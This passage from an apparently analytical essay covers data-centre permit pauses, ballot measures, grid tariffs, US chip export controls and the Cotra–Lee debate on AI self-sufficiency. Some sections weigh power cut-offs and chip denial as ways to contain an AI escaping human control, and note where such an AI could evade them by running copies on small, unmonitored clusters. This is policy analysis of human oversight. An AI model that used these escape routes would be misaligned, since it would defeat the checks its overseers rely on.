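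This second pause was short and incomplete. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that two campaign groups found the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects within days of the order. The governor's office denied that the agency had approved any permits. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and its first permit afterwards appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

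The pause on grid approvals was apparently still in force on 28 November. ERCOT is due to report its findings by 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later. The decision may then pass to a new governor. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

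In August, after Abbott's announcement, the EIA cut its forecast of growth in Texas's electricity load in 2027 from 14 per cent to 6 per cent, Infobae (2026) reports, citing Reuters. Some of the growth removed from the forecast may still arrive later or in another state, and the revision reflects what the agency expects the pause to do, not a measured effect.

Most of the 474 GW was never likely to be built. In September, ERCOT left 373 projects totalling 302 GW out of Batch Zero. Removing speculative projects does the industry little harm and may help serious developers, who would have fewer rivals in the queue. The EIA's revision is better evidence that the pause matters, because a forecast of 14 per cent growth had already left out nearly all the speculative demand.

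A pause costs a developer the most once the building is finished. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $10 billion per gigawatt, a completed 100 MW site loses about $83 million in revenue for each month of delay, more than ten times what it would spend on electricity. A regulator who can delay a connection therefore has much more leverage than one who can only raise the price of electricity.

### New York and Maine

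Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on large data centres, which would have stopped permits and construction for those over 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April 2026 because it made no exception for a $550 million project in Jay. According to NEPM's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026), the 82 MW data centre would replace a paper mill that closed in 2023, and local officials wanted the tax revenue and jobs. According to IT Brew's *After Maine data center moratorium veto, one project expected to move forward* (2026), the legislature failed to override the veto on 29 April, and Mills set up an advisory council instead.

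The Maine bill would have made the whole state a coalition, in Emerson's terms. It failed because of one town that had more to gain from a deal than from a joint refusal.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul told reporters in May that she was not considering a flat-out moratorium. The legislature passed one in June for data centres of 20 MW or more. On 14 July, Hochul ordered her own pause of up to a year for sites of about 50 MW or more. By 23 November, she had neither signed nor vetoed the legislature's stricter bill, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), and she has until the end of the year to decide.

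The bill may have helped Hochul bargain with the industry, because rejecting her pause could now leave companies with a stricter one. WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that when she announced the order, the trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, said that "twelve months is far too long". By October, the group supported her approach over the legislature's.

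WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that at least 15 other states are considering a ban or pause. New York voters supported Hochul's order by two to one in an August poll, but only 2 per cent of likely voters in a later poll called data centres the most important issue in the governor's race. A politician could therefore gain from opposing data centres, then compromise later without losing many votes.

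### What voters decided in November

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one result went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some towns there banned all data centres, and others banned those using more than 25 MW. A Wisconsin community chose to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

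According to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), 77 per cent of voters on these ballot measures rejected data centre development. The places that voted do not represent the whole country, because citizens who opposed data centres had put many of the questions on the ballot. Some of the votes were only advisory, and counts of the measures differ slightly. A campaign group claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, this spending did little to weaken the opposition.

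The effect on construction has been much smaller than the margins suggest. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects. Their combined capacity is 2.3 GW, about 6 per cent of the 38 GW that developers expect to bring online by 2027. This suggests that most bans so far have been in places that developers could avoid, although the count misses any projects that developers never proposed because of a ban.

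Developers can also build below the size limits. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW while their largest projects face delays. These sites would fall under New York's 50 MW threshold, and the smaller ones would fall under the 25 MW limit in several Ohio towns. Forty 25 MW sites would total a gigawatt. They would suit inference, which doesn't need every chip in one place, but would be harder to use for a single large training run.

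Loudoun County matters more than most places because it is in Northern Virginia's data centre cluster. Developers want to be there for the existing network of data centres and cables, which undeveloped land in another state lacks. The county's board voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (2026).

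### What communities and utilities have won

Most governments have used their leverage to set terms, and few have refused data centres outright. The table shows some of these terms. Its sources are Kern and National Law Review for Texas, National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026) for California, Brown's *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* for New York, and CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) for Illinois.

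| Place | What developers would pay or accept | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | Most of the cost of grid upgrades, and disconnection in an emergency | Law since 2025 |
| Texas, standard contract | The full cost of connecting, a minimum bill, and audits | Open for comment until 14 December |
| California | Electricity rates that cover the cost of serving large data centres | Law from January 2027, with the rates still to be set |
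| New York | Higher rates or their own power, and investment in the grid | Planned during the pause |
| Illinois | Yearly payments to host communities | Bill stalled |

A special rate, or tariff, can protect other customers from paying for equipment that a data centre asked for but doesn't use. Unused capacity is common because data centres often fill up gradually. Suppose a utility spends $50 million a year on equipment to supply a site with 500 MW, but the site draws only 200 MW at first. If the utility charges by use, the site pays $20 million and other customers cover the remaining $30 million. If the contract sets a minimum bill at 80 per cent of the agreed peak, the site pays $40 million and other customers cover $10 million.

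President Trump persuaded technology companies, governors and utilities to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge", under which data centres would pay their own costs. A pledge is weaker than a tariff because the utility can't enforce it by sending a bill. The pledge may also leave open which costs count as the data centre's own.

Agreements to use less power at peak times can benefit both sides. Google has agreed with American utilities to cut up to 1 GW of demand in critical periods, and the IEA suggests offering faster connections to developers who accept such terms. At OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt, a 100 MW site that shut down for 100 hours a year would lose about $11 million in revenue a year, but would gain $83 million if the agreement let it open a month sooner. The grid could do without a new power plant that would be needed for only a few hours a year.

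California offers data centres faster court review of environmental lawsuits if the developer pays the full cost of connecting to the grid and causes no net increase in fossil fuel use. According to Mondaq's *California’s Governor Signs Nation’s “Most Comprehensive” Data Center Laws* (2026), the site must also have enough zero-carbon storage to run at full demand for at least four hours. A 500 MW site would need at least 2,000 MWh.

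Payments to host communities are harder to judge. Oracle's representatives have said that Abilene will collect about $30 million a year from the Stargate campus, even after a tax reduction. Six of the campus's eight buildings have a combined capacity of 618 MW, so all eight might have about 820 MW. If each gigawatt supports $10 billion in revenue a year, the campus would support $8.2 billion, and Abilene would get less than half a per cent of it. That is far from the equal split in Nash's benchmark, although this comparison uses revenue rather than profit.

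Abilene's sales tax revenue through May was 34 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous year, while rents have risen by nearly 50 per cent. Oracle's representatives expect 1,000 long-term jobs, but the *Texas Tribune* estimated that running the campus would take about 100 people. A town that relies on this tax revenue will find it harder to threaten the site later.

### Whether data centres raise household bills

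In a study published in *Nature Energy*, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated how data centres affected prices on four American grids. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports their estimate that data centres raised 2025 wholesale prices by nearly 20 per cent in California's southern Bay Area and by almost 17 per cent around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale prices are what utilities pay for power, and make up 30 to 50 per cent of a household bill. If utilities passed on the whole increase, a Bay Area bill would rise by 6 to 10 per cent.

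Feng and You also found that data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38 per cent, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025. That left more than $5 billion for others to pay, and the burden fell hardest on lower-income and rural households. These figures are estimates, since nobody can observe what prices would have been without the data centres, but they give communities good reason to want binding tariffs.

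The national average is weaker evidence. The EIA expects households to pay 18.2 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2026, up from 17.2 cents in 2025. Data centres may explain part of this increase, but other things were also pushing energy prices up, including the conflict in the Middle East.

The IEA argues that data centres need not raise electricity prices, and can lower them where a grid has spare capacity. Much of a power system's cost is fixed, so a large, steady customer can spread that cost over more electricity. For example, a hypothetical grid with fixed costs of $1 billion a year that sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours from existing plants, that charge falls to 8.3 cents.

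Now suppose the data centre needs new plants and lines that cost $400 million a year. If all customers share the cost, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. It stays at or below 10 cents only if the new equipment costs $200 million a year or less, or if the data centre pays for the rest. The IEA thinks large data centres are likely to require new investment because they are concentrated in a few places and are built faster than the grid can expand. The tariff determines whether other customers help pay for that investment.

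### Gas plants as a way around the grid

Developers who can't get a grid connection may build their own gas plants, but this is expensive because they need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than demand. A 1 GW data centre would need 13 to 17 turbines of 100 MW, although ten would be enough if none ever stopped and demand never changed. A grid avoids much of this extra expense because thousands of customers share the same spare plants.

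Turbines also take about five years to arrive. Only about a fifth of the onsite gas projects the IEA tracks in the United States have begun clearing land or building. The agency expects about 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If those figures are the plants' capacity, the plants would reliably supply about 9 to 21 GW of data centres.

That is enough for many of the largest AI sites but not for the whole industry. The insurance broker Howden calculated that data centres would have to get up to 58 per cent of their power, or roughly 110 GW, from outside the grid by 2030 if their demand kept growing at current rates and their share of grid capacity did not rise above its 2025 level. Howden itself thinks that much off-grid power is unlikely. The IEA's highest figure for onsite gas is about a quarter of the 110 GW.

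For an individual developer, though, onsite gas can be a strong fallback. Kern finds that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have both a customer and their own power. Chevron, for example, is building a plant for Microsoft with no grid connection. The wait for turbines matters less to a company that ordered them years ago.

A developer that generates its own power from onsite gas still needs government approval. The plant requires an air permit and usually a pipeline, and a governor can order a halt to permits as well as grid connections, as happened in Texas. Onsite gas also gives neighbours a new reason to object, as xAI's turbines did in Memphis. The developer now depends on the environmental regulator and the gas supplier instead of the utility, and they may or may not be easier to deal with.

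Arshad reports that some states now require data centres to supply their own power. This protects other customers from the cost of new power plants, but it also reduces the state's leverage, because a utility cannot pressure a site by threatening to disconnect it once the site can run without the grid.

### Moving to another state or country

Companies often warn that they will build elsewhere, and the evidence on local bans suggests that many can. Texas law now requires developers to disclose whether they have made duplicate requests in other parts of the state. This helps regulators judge how strong a developer's fallback is, although the law doesn't cover applications in other states, such as Oklahoma or Ohio.

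A developer's threat to leave gets weaker as more places set similar terms. A developer that New York turned away in mid-July 2026 could have tried Texas instead, but within three weeks Texas had a pause too. But the two states had not coordinated, and each state still gains by staying open when others don't. When Maine's governor vetoed the moratorium, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity praised her for showing that the state was open for business.

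AI companies can avoid American voters by building data centres abroad, but they still have to secure power. Ireland requires new data centres to provide new electricity generation, and Singapore makes companies compete for a limited amount of data centre capacity. A country with plentiful power may still lack cables, skilled staff or a government that companies trust with their most valuable models.

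Relocation also limits how much any one refusal can reduce the world's supply of compute. As long as memory and chip packaging are the tightest limits on that supply, a company that can't install its chips in Texas will probably install them somewhere else. A refusal by Texas can change where the chips go and how long they sit idle. Refusals would reduce the total for long only if they covered so much of the available power that companies had nowhere else to install the chips.

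### Attacks on data centres

Governments and armed groups can also attack data centres, which were among the targets in the 2026 war in the Middle East. The IEA treats such attacks as evidence that data centres have become critical infrastructure. Owners now have to consider the risk of attack when they choose a site.

In Mohseni's model, people who can destroy part of an AI's output can get better terms even from an AI that no longer needs them. Large data centres are plausible targets because they are fixed in place and visible from space. But the threat has to cover a large share of the AI's capacity. In one of Mohseni's examples, people would need to threaten roughly a fifth of it. The largest operating site, at 946 MW, is less than 6 per cent of the 17 GW in the IEA's survey of AI data centres, so an attacker would have to destroy at least four sites of that size to remove a fifth of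 the surveyed capacity.

The attacks in the war are weak evidence about a conflict with AI, because they show only that people will strike data centres when they are already fighting other people. An AI's owners, customers and host country would usually be on the same side as the people who might want to stop it, and destroying its data centre would hurt all of them. Attacks also encourage owners to spread their chips over more places, which would make later threats less effective.

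### Whether the leverage reaches how AI behaves

The terms communities have won so far concern where data centres go, what they use and who pays. The Texas audit includes questions about water, noise and ownership, but none of the questions Abbott listed is about which AI models a site will train or run. California's new reporting rules cover energy, water and equipment. A developer could meet all these requirements while training a dangerous model.

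Some writers on AI safety propose using energy systems to close this gap. Before a very large site could connect, its owner would have to disclose whether the site would train or run leading AI models, who could use them, and how to shut them down. Grid operators lack the expertise to judge AI models, so a separate safety agency would check the disclosures. A site that failed the check might get a smaller connection, wait longer, or lose the right to expand.

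The proposal would also give authorities a way to cut power in an emergency, for instance if a site seemed to be running an AI that was attacking other computer systems. Grid operators already disconnect customers to prevent wider failures, as ERCOT did across Texas during a winter crisis in February 2021. In Québec, the public utility can order cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand to 5 per cent of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Such rules could apply to AI data centres with few technical changes.

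An AI trying to escape human control would then have to defeat the software meant to contain it and also secure electricity, fuel and staff. Even if it could eventually secure them, the preparation would take time and might expose the attempt. This is a narrower version of AI Impacts' argument that people would notice an AI trying to run its own grid.

Cutting the power works best against a large training run in a known place. It works much less well against a finished model, because copies could keep running on a few racks elsewhere. A site might also have batteries and generators that keep it running for hours or days after the utility cuts it off. Hospitals and banks may depend on the same building, so officials could hesitate in exactly the situation a shutdown rule was written for. A government that could demand the names of an AI company's customers, or switch off its computers, might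 use that authority against political opponents.

This proposal also conflicts with what many voters want. Households are safest from higher bills when a data centre builds its own power plant, but a safety agency would want the site to depend on a grid that someone else controls. A state that wanted both could write the same disclosure and shutdown conditions into the air permit for an onsite plant. It would then need inspectors who could reach the plant and were willing to turn it off.

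## Whether withholding chips gives lasting control over AI

A developer that can't buy leading AI chips has few other ways to get them, whereas one that can't get a grid connection can build a gas plant. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the best test so far of how much leverage withholding chips gives a country, and how long that leverage lasts.

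### Why chips are easier to control than software

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue from four properties of compute that governments can control it more easily than the other things AI needs. A chip is a physical object with a limited capacity, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost.

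Large AI systems are detectable because they need thousands of chips, big buildings, cooling and a lot of power. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would draw more than 25 MW. A regulator can use these signs to learn who can train advanced models, then require those companies to report what they are doing. But someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building doesn't reveal what its chips are computing.

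Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. Ideas are much harder to withhold, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A government can direct the supply of chips towards uses it favours and cut off a developer that breaks the rules.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. If each of 20,000 chips does 10^15 operations a second, they can do at most about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. The inspector can rule out a larger training run without seeing the company's software, so a law can set numerical limits.

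Finally, the supply of AI chips is concentrated, which lets a government enforce a rule through a handful of manufacturers instead of thousands of buyers. The narrowest steps are these:

| Step | Main suppliers | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| Designing leading AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | Most |
| Making the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
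| Manufacturing leading AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost all |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all |

Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to use these properties. Countries could keep an international register of AI chips. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can connect to each other, which would make it hard to assemble enough for a large training run. Several parties could share control over a group of chips, so that none could start a risky run alone. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable. They warn that such controls could invade privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and that the controls give buyers a reason to evade the rules or build a separate supply chain.

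### Four years of export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. BIS said its early rules aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips that matter for military advantage. By December 2024 the aims had widened. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists them as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

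The next table compares the American measures with China's. It also draws on Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | – |
| October 2023 | Covers chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, and sales to Chinese companies' overseas operations | – |
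| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| January 2025 | Announces a worldwide licensing system | – |
| April–May 2025 | Says it will not enforce the worldwide system | Restricts seven rare earth elements |
| October–November 2025 | Agrees a trade truce | Widens its rare earth controls, then suspends several measures |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | – |
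| November 2026 | Restricts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad | Extends its suspensions into January 2027 |

The rule of November 2026 addresses a large gap: a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could still rent one in, say, Malaysia. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That amount equals about 750 H100 chips, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). At 35 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 12 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, so the rule allows small projects but not the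 training of a leading model.

The control can also apply to chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts using its chips to provide the restricted access. The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though it exempts many American-owned operators. Within ten days, Nvidia had paused some orders in the four Asian countries, Investing News Network reports.

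### The chips that Beijing turned away

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales tested what would happen if the United States offered China better chips. The H200 is powerful but not Nvidia's best. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, exports to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and chips that passed through the United States on the way were subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

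From December 2025 to May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to licensing data that Head Topics reports. Very few arrived. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that on 14 July, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s.

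Chinese companies needed Beijing's approval as well as an American licence to import Nvidia's H200 chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs*, citing Reuters, reports that several large internet companies later received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong warehouses.

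The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would average $4,000 per chip, while sellers in China were asking over $100,000 per chip for complete servers. Some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong in other ways, or the estimate may be much too high. If it is right, Beijing has held back enough computing power to do a run of 10^26 operations in under six days.

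Chinese officials wanted companies to use domestic chips where they could, especially for inference. China has already seen Washington tighten, loosen and tighten its rules again, so it has reason to improve its fallback in bargaining by accepting worse chips now in exchange for a supply that nobody else can cut off. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but did not explain why.

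### What the controls have cost China

Prices suggest that China is short of good chips. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for an eight-chip H200 server, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply worldwide, so export controls don't explain all of that increase. But Chinese companies are also buying weaker chips that American rules allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million such Nvidia graphics cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

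Chinese-designed chips have gained a large share of the home market, James reports, although The AZB says they can't yet match the H200's capabilities. Their sales also overstate what China can make by itself, because foreign companies manufacture some of them. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, says that Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip business. Some Chinese designers had avoided needing a licence by getting a packaging or testing company to confirm that the rules didn't cover their chips. The November rule narrowed that exemption, and Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers that they would hold back some orders until Washington approved them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips this affects.

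Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports these estimates and notes that the rule's effect depends on enforcement. If China could no longer rent any compute abroad and nothing replaced it, the country would lose about a third of its expected compute. But if the rest grew 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide sales of AI computing power have, China would make up the loss in a little over five months.

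Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the best American models by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The estimate doesn't show how large the gap would have been without export controls. It also depends on test scores, which a Chinese developer can raise by training on an American model's answers. And it compares only the best models, so it wouldn't reflect a shortage of inference compute that kept a country from serving as many customers or running as many agents.

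### Why an advantage in chips produces a delay

Even controls that work well may only postpone a rival's progress. Suppose one country always has ten times as much compute as another. In both countries, compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and better software triples the productivity of each unit every year. The effective compute for training then grows 7.5-fold a year, and the country with less compute reaches each level about 14 months after the other, however long the controls last.

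A delay of fourteen months might still be long enough to find a dangerous ability in the leading country's models and prepare defences before others have it. But the delay gives the leading country no say over what its rival does with the ability afterwards. To make the delay grow, controls would have to slow the growth of the rival's compute as well as reduce the amount it has. The restrictions on manufacturing equipment and memory are meant to do this, which is one reason they may matter more in the long run than restrictions on finished chips.

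Diverting chips to China shortens the delay that withholding them causes. American authorities investigated for more than two years whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had sent chips to China, and blacklisted it in November 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with the rules. AI chips last about six years, so any chip diverted when the investigation began would have been through about a third of its life by the time the government acted. Prosecutors have also brought cases, including one in March 2026 against three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecution can deter smugglers, but it doesn't undo the computing already done.

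The November rule may work better against rented compute than earlier rules did against smuggled chips, because a data centre keeps running under the same owner and needs new chips from the same suppliers. BIS expects exporters to obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns those customers, and a data centre that won't provide them risks losing its supply of chips.

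### China's leverage over minerals

China can withhold materials that American companies need. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony. China is also the largest producer of germanium. These materials are used in products ranging from semiconductors to satellites and weapons.

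The controls China imposed in 2025 helped push Washington to back down in that year's trade war, according to The Straits Times. NDTV Profit describes an unspoken bargain that followed, in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions and China let minerals flow. Neither side has fully kept to it. American officials complained that rare earth magnets were arriving more slowly than expected, and Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that rare earth shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the trade war escalated.

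The United States then announced the November rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so the threat to cut off minerals did not prevent it. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. A week later, China extended the suspension of its mineral ban for only two months. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist, told VOA that exporters still need ordinary licences and still can't sell to the American military. China therefore gave up little and can restore the full ban in January.

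Each country also tries to stop the other from becoming less dependent on it. The United States restricts the equipment China needs to make its own chips. In June 2026, China banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies, including MP Materials, which operates the only active rare earth mine in the United States, according to China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026). The analysts it cites saw this as a limited response that avoided damaging the wider relationship.

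China's leverage probably won't last as long as that of the United States. Refining gallium or rare earths is dirty and often unprofitable, but other countries know how to do it, while only ASML has sold a machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within ten months. That seems optimistic, and factories could run out of magnets years before new refineries open. For now, each side can harm the other enough that a complete cut-off would damage both.

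### Limiting AI development by agreement

Countries could also agree to use chips to slow AI development. Sastry and colleagues suggest this when they list changing the pace of AI progress among the possible uses of compute policy. Unlike export controls, such an agreement would require each side to let the other check how many chips it has and what it uses the largest groups of them for.

The chip count would have to be accurate. Suppose two countries each declare a million H100s and agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. If inspectors missed 5 per cent of one country's chips, those 50,000 chips could reach that limit in 66 days. Inspectors might still find them by their power use of about 70 MW, but only if they knew where to look.

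Export controls have made it harder to count China's chips. When China bought its best chips openly from Nvidia, the company's sales records gave a fair idea of how many it had. Diverted chips and chips that China makes itself don't appear in those records. Rented chips are a partial exception, because the new customer checks should produce better information about who uses them.

A fixed limit would also weaken as software improved. Doing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 33,000 H100s and 46 MW, which is hard to hide. If the compute needed for the same ability fell threefold a year, then after three years that ability would take about 1,200 chips and less than 2 MW. If it fell tenfold a year, 33 chips would be enough. Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would soon have to inspect ordinary offices and universities. An agreement on chips is therefore much better suited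 to slowing the most advanced models for a few years than to stopping an existing ability from spreading.

China and the United States are still a long way from such an agreement. At meetings earlier in 2026, they promised to improve communication about AI risks, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their disputes over chips and export controls remained after the November summit. Washington might offer chips in return for limits on how China uses them. The H200 episode suggests that Beijing would value this offer less than one might expect, because it was reluctant to take such chips even without that condition. Beijing might be more interested in limits that applied equally to American companies.

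### Leverage over AI systems themselves

Export controls determine which companies can use advanced chips but do little to control how an AI behaves. An American company can buy as many chips as it can afford and train a model its own staff can't control.

An AI with its own goals would be a weaker opponent than China in two respects. It has no mines or chip factories, so if it were refused chips, it couldn't retaliate by withholding supplies from the seller's factories. It would also find it harder to wait years for a new supply chain, because its owner might replace it first.

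But refusing to sell new chips would do little to stop an AI that was already running on chips with years of life left. The data centre's operator could disconnect those chips, and Sastry and colleagues note that an operator can expel a hacker once it detects the intrusion. But as with a power cut, copies of the AI could keep running elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, so the 750 chips that the November rule allows could run about 20 copies if each needed 36. Rules for large clusters would miss an AI on that scale. Checks on who rents small amounts of compute might catch it, but they would affect many more ordinary customers, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls.

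A complete Chinese supply chain would weaken this leverage further, because each of the two countries could then offer developers better terms than the other. If one government cut off a developer because its AI was dangerous, the developer could buy chips from the other country, unless that government also refused to supply it.

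## When AI could do without human suppliers

People still have to make the chips that AI runs on, whichever country sells them. If AI systems and robots could make their own chips and generate their own electricity, nobody could stop them by withholding supplies. The four views disagree most about how soon that could happen.

### What an AI would have to do by itself

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR describes the end of this dependence by imagining that every person on Earth suddenly dies. AI systems are self-sufficient if they could then keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, using the chips, factories, power plants and robots they already had. Cotra finds this test useful partly because an AI that killed everyone before it could pass would also destroy itself.

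AI systems without human suppliers would first have to keep themselves running, using robots to operate, repair and eventually replace power plants and data centres. They could at first run more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that, they would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build more data centres, power plants and robots. Growth on a very large scale would require new sources of energy and materials, and protection from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

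An AI that knew how to do all this could still fail the test if people ran the power plants by hand, because it might not be able to build robots quickly enough to keep the grid going after those people died. Cotra doubts that such a gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies adopt new technology quickly and could take over slower parts of their supply chain. That seems too short for heavy equipment, since a gas turbine can take five years to arrive.

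### How far apart the forecasts are

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics for the publication Understanding AI, debated when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years and might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

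Lee's main reason is that earlier robots have spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch around a university at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from common. Lee suspects that repairs, engineering work and low profit margins held them back. Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99 per cent of situations a decade ago, but predicting when they would reach 99.99 per cent proved very hard.

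He thinks the first robot with all the abilities of a human body is not close, and he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years after that to reach 100 million or a billion of them. Both of his examples come from ordinary businesses that had to make money from each robot. AI companies desperate for chips and power might accept losses for longer.

### Hands, brains and repairs

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee would not be surprised if AI were clever enough to be self-sufficient within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough good robot bodies to control.

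He points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to record the data they would need to learn this skill. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to do what cameras can't.

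Lee also worries about repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on one charge and break down within days, while a human body can work for decades. Durability matters a great deal for self-sufficiency. Suppose, as an invented example, that making one robot takes 1,000 hours of robot work, including all the mining and parts, and that each robot works 20 hours a day. A robot that wears out after 30 days does only 600 hours of work, so the robots can't replace themselves. They break even if each lasts 50 days. A robot that lasts two years does 14,600 hours of work, so it can make its own replacement and spend the other 13,600 hours on chips and power plants.

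Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with poor hands, though people might have to redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

### How many robots there are

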